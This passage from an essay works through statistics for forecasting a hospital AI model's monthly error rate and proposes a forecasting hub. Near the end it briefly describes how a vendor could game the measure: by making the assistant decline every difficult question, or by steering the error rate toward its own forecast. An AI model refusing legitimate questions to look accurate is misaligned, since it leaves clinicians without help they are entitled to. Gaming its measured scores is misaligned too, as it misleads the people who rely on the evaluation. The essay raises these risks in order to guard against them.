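√(0.08 × 0.92 / 400) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points

The measured rate will therefore be between about 5.3% and 10.7% in 95% of months, so even a team that knew the true rate would need a 95% interval that wide. Sampling alone can make consecutive months differ by almost 4 points.

Small differences between teams mean little under these conditions. If the true error rate is 8%, a team that always predicts 8% will be closer to the measured rate than a team that always predicts 9% in only a little over 60% of months. If the teams are scored by squared error, the better team's average lead would take about two and a half years to reach twice its standard error. A serious failure would show up much sooner. If the error rate doubled to 16%, the pharmacists would find about 64 wrong answers in a month instead of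 32, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

Splitting the results by software version makes the noise worse. If the vendor updates the assistant mid-month, each version has about 200 cases, and the change has to exceed about 5 points before it stands out. Twenty hospitals with 400 cases each would give much more precise figures, but an update would reach all twenty at once, so they would provide only one test of whether the teams can anticipate its effect.

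The hospital could save money by letting an AI judge do the labeling. Suppose the judge flags 80% of wrong answers and 3% of correct ones. If the true error rate is 8%, the measured rate is 9.2%. If the judge's vendor updates it and it starts flagging 6% of correct answers, the measured rate rises to 11.9%, although the assistant hasn't changed. Having the pharmacists regrade a random part of the sample every month would reveal that the judge had changed.

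Rare harms are beyond the reach of such a sample. If a harm occurs in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 100,000, an evaluator needs enough harm-free cases to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 300,000

At 400 cases a month, collecting 300,000 cases would take more than 60 years. A single month without harm only shows that the rate is probably below about 1 in 130. Even an assistant with a true rate of 1 in a million has a 26% chance of causing at least one harm in 300,000 cases and failing the test by bad luck. For rare harms, the hospital would have to rely on incident reports from every conversation and on deliberate tests of dangerous situations, and neither gives a simple estimate of the rate.

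### Estimating the error rate before deployment

A hospital that hasn't yet installed the assistant has no monthly error rate to forecast from. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) proposes a method for this situation. It needs labeled cases from a hospital where outcomes are known for at least some patients, but only unlabeled records from the new hospital. It corrects for differences between the two hospitals' patients and for doctors ordering tests, and so learning outcomes, more often for some patients than for others.

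Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. The old hospital has 800 younger patients and 200 older ones, so the model's true error rate there is 8%. But the outcome is known only for patients who get a certain test, and doctors order it for a quarter of the younger patients and all the older ones. The model makes 10 + 40 = 50 errors on the 400 tested patients, so its measured error rate is 12.5%.

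At the new hospital, 60% of patients are older. Each tested patient gets a weight:

weight = (share of such patients at new hospital / share at old hospital) × (1 / chance of a test)

The weight is (0.4/0.8) × 4 = 2 for a younger patient and (0.6/0.2) × 1 = 3 for an older one. The weighted errors are 10 × 2 + 40 × 3 = 140 out of a weighted total of 1,000 patients, so the estimate for the new hospital is 14%, which is correct.

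Real patients differ in many ways at once, and estimated weights can be badly wrong. Ulichney and Coston therefore combine the weights with a second model, which predicts the error for each kind of patient, so that moderate mistakes in one part affect the result less. They tested the method on US intensive-care records with simulated outcomes. At all three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the original hospital, it had the least bias of the four methods compared. With real outcomes, the methods sometimes disagreed, and nobody could check which was right because untested patients' outcomes were unknown.

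The method needs four assumptions. Among patients with the same recorded features, doctors' choice of whom to test must be unrelated to the outcome. The relation between features and outcome must be the same at both hospitals. Every kind of patient at the old hospital must have some chance of being tested, and the new hospital's patients must resemble patients at the old one. An evaluator can't verify the first two assumptions from the data available before deployment. In the example, if the relation differs at the new hospital and the model fails on 30% of older patients there, the true failure rate is 20%, but the estimate is still 14%. Ulichney and Coston found that every method they tested became more biased as these two assumptions failed.

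The method can handle changed inputs but not a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. It is probably also harder to apply to a language assistant than to a model that uses age and blood pressure, because patients can ask about a new drug that is not in the old hospital's data. A hub could still include the method, and its record across many hospitals would then indicate how often its assumptions hold well enough.

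### Arguments for and against a hub

A hospital that chooses an assistant by its benchmark score is relying on a forecast that usually nobody scores. A hub would record that forecast alongside other teams' forecasts and a simple baseline. Large errors would show within a month or two, whereas Google Flu Trends overestimated flu for more than a year before the problem made headlines. The workload is modest. If two pharmacists each spent five minutes on each of 400 answers a month, the reviews would take about 67 hours in total. The hubs' software is free, and if AI forecasts behave like epidemic ones, four to six teams would provide most of the benefit of combining forecasts.

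The first objection to a hub is that pharmacists may not judge outcomes consistently. They may disagree about whether an incomplete answer is wrong, and their standards may rise as they get used to good answers. The hub could check for changing standards by mixing some old answers into each month's sample, though this would require more labels. This check wouldn't be enough for tasks such as drafting a letter, where people may not agree on what counts as an error.

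Private data is another obstacle. *Position* (Lee, 2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, notes that data on how people use AI are often proprietary and inconsistently logged. Even evaluators with special access can't always publish what they saw. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Labs also rarely share data on pretraining loss, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's curve in response to OpenAI's. A hub could work with less, since it needs to publish only the monthly error count, not the conversations. But teams that see only past error counts may find it hard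 to beat persistence.

If the vendor released updates without notice, teams would partly be guessing its release schedule. The hospital could require advance notice in its contract. Teams could then submit one forecast for the current version and another for its replacement, and the hub would score whichever applied.

Vendors can also influence the outcome, which flu forecasters can hardly do. Epoch AI mentions that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. Drawing the sample from real conversations after the month ends prevents a vendor from preparing for particular questions. The vendor could still make the assistant decline every difficult question, which would lower the error rate and make the assistant less useful. The rubric therefore has to state when a refusal counts as an error. A vendor that also entered forecasts could steer the error rate toward its own prediction,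 so the hub should probably exclude vendors from the ranking.

Forecasts may change the error rate they are predicting. If the teams predict an error rate of 15%, the hospital may send difficult questions to a pharmacist, and the assistant's error rate may end up at 8%. A short horizon gives less protection here than it does for flu, because a hospital can change its use of an assistant within a day. The hub could keep the forecasts sealed until the month is over. That would protect the scores, but the hospital couldn't act on the forecasts, so sealing makes most sense during a trial period, while the hospital learns which teams to trust.
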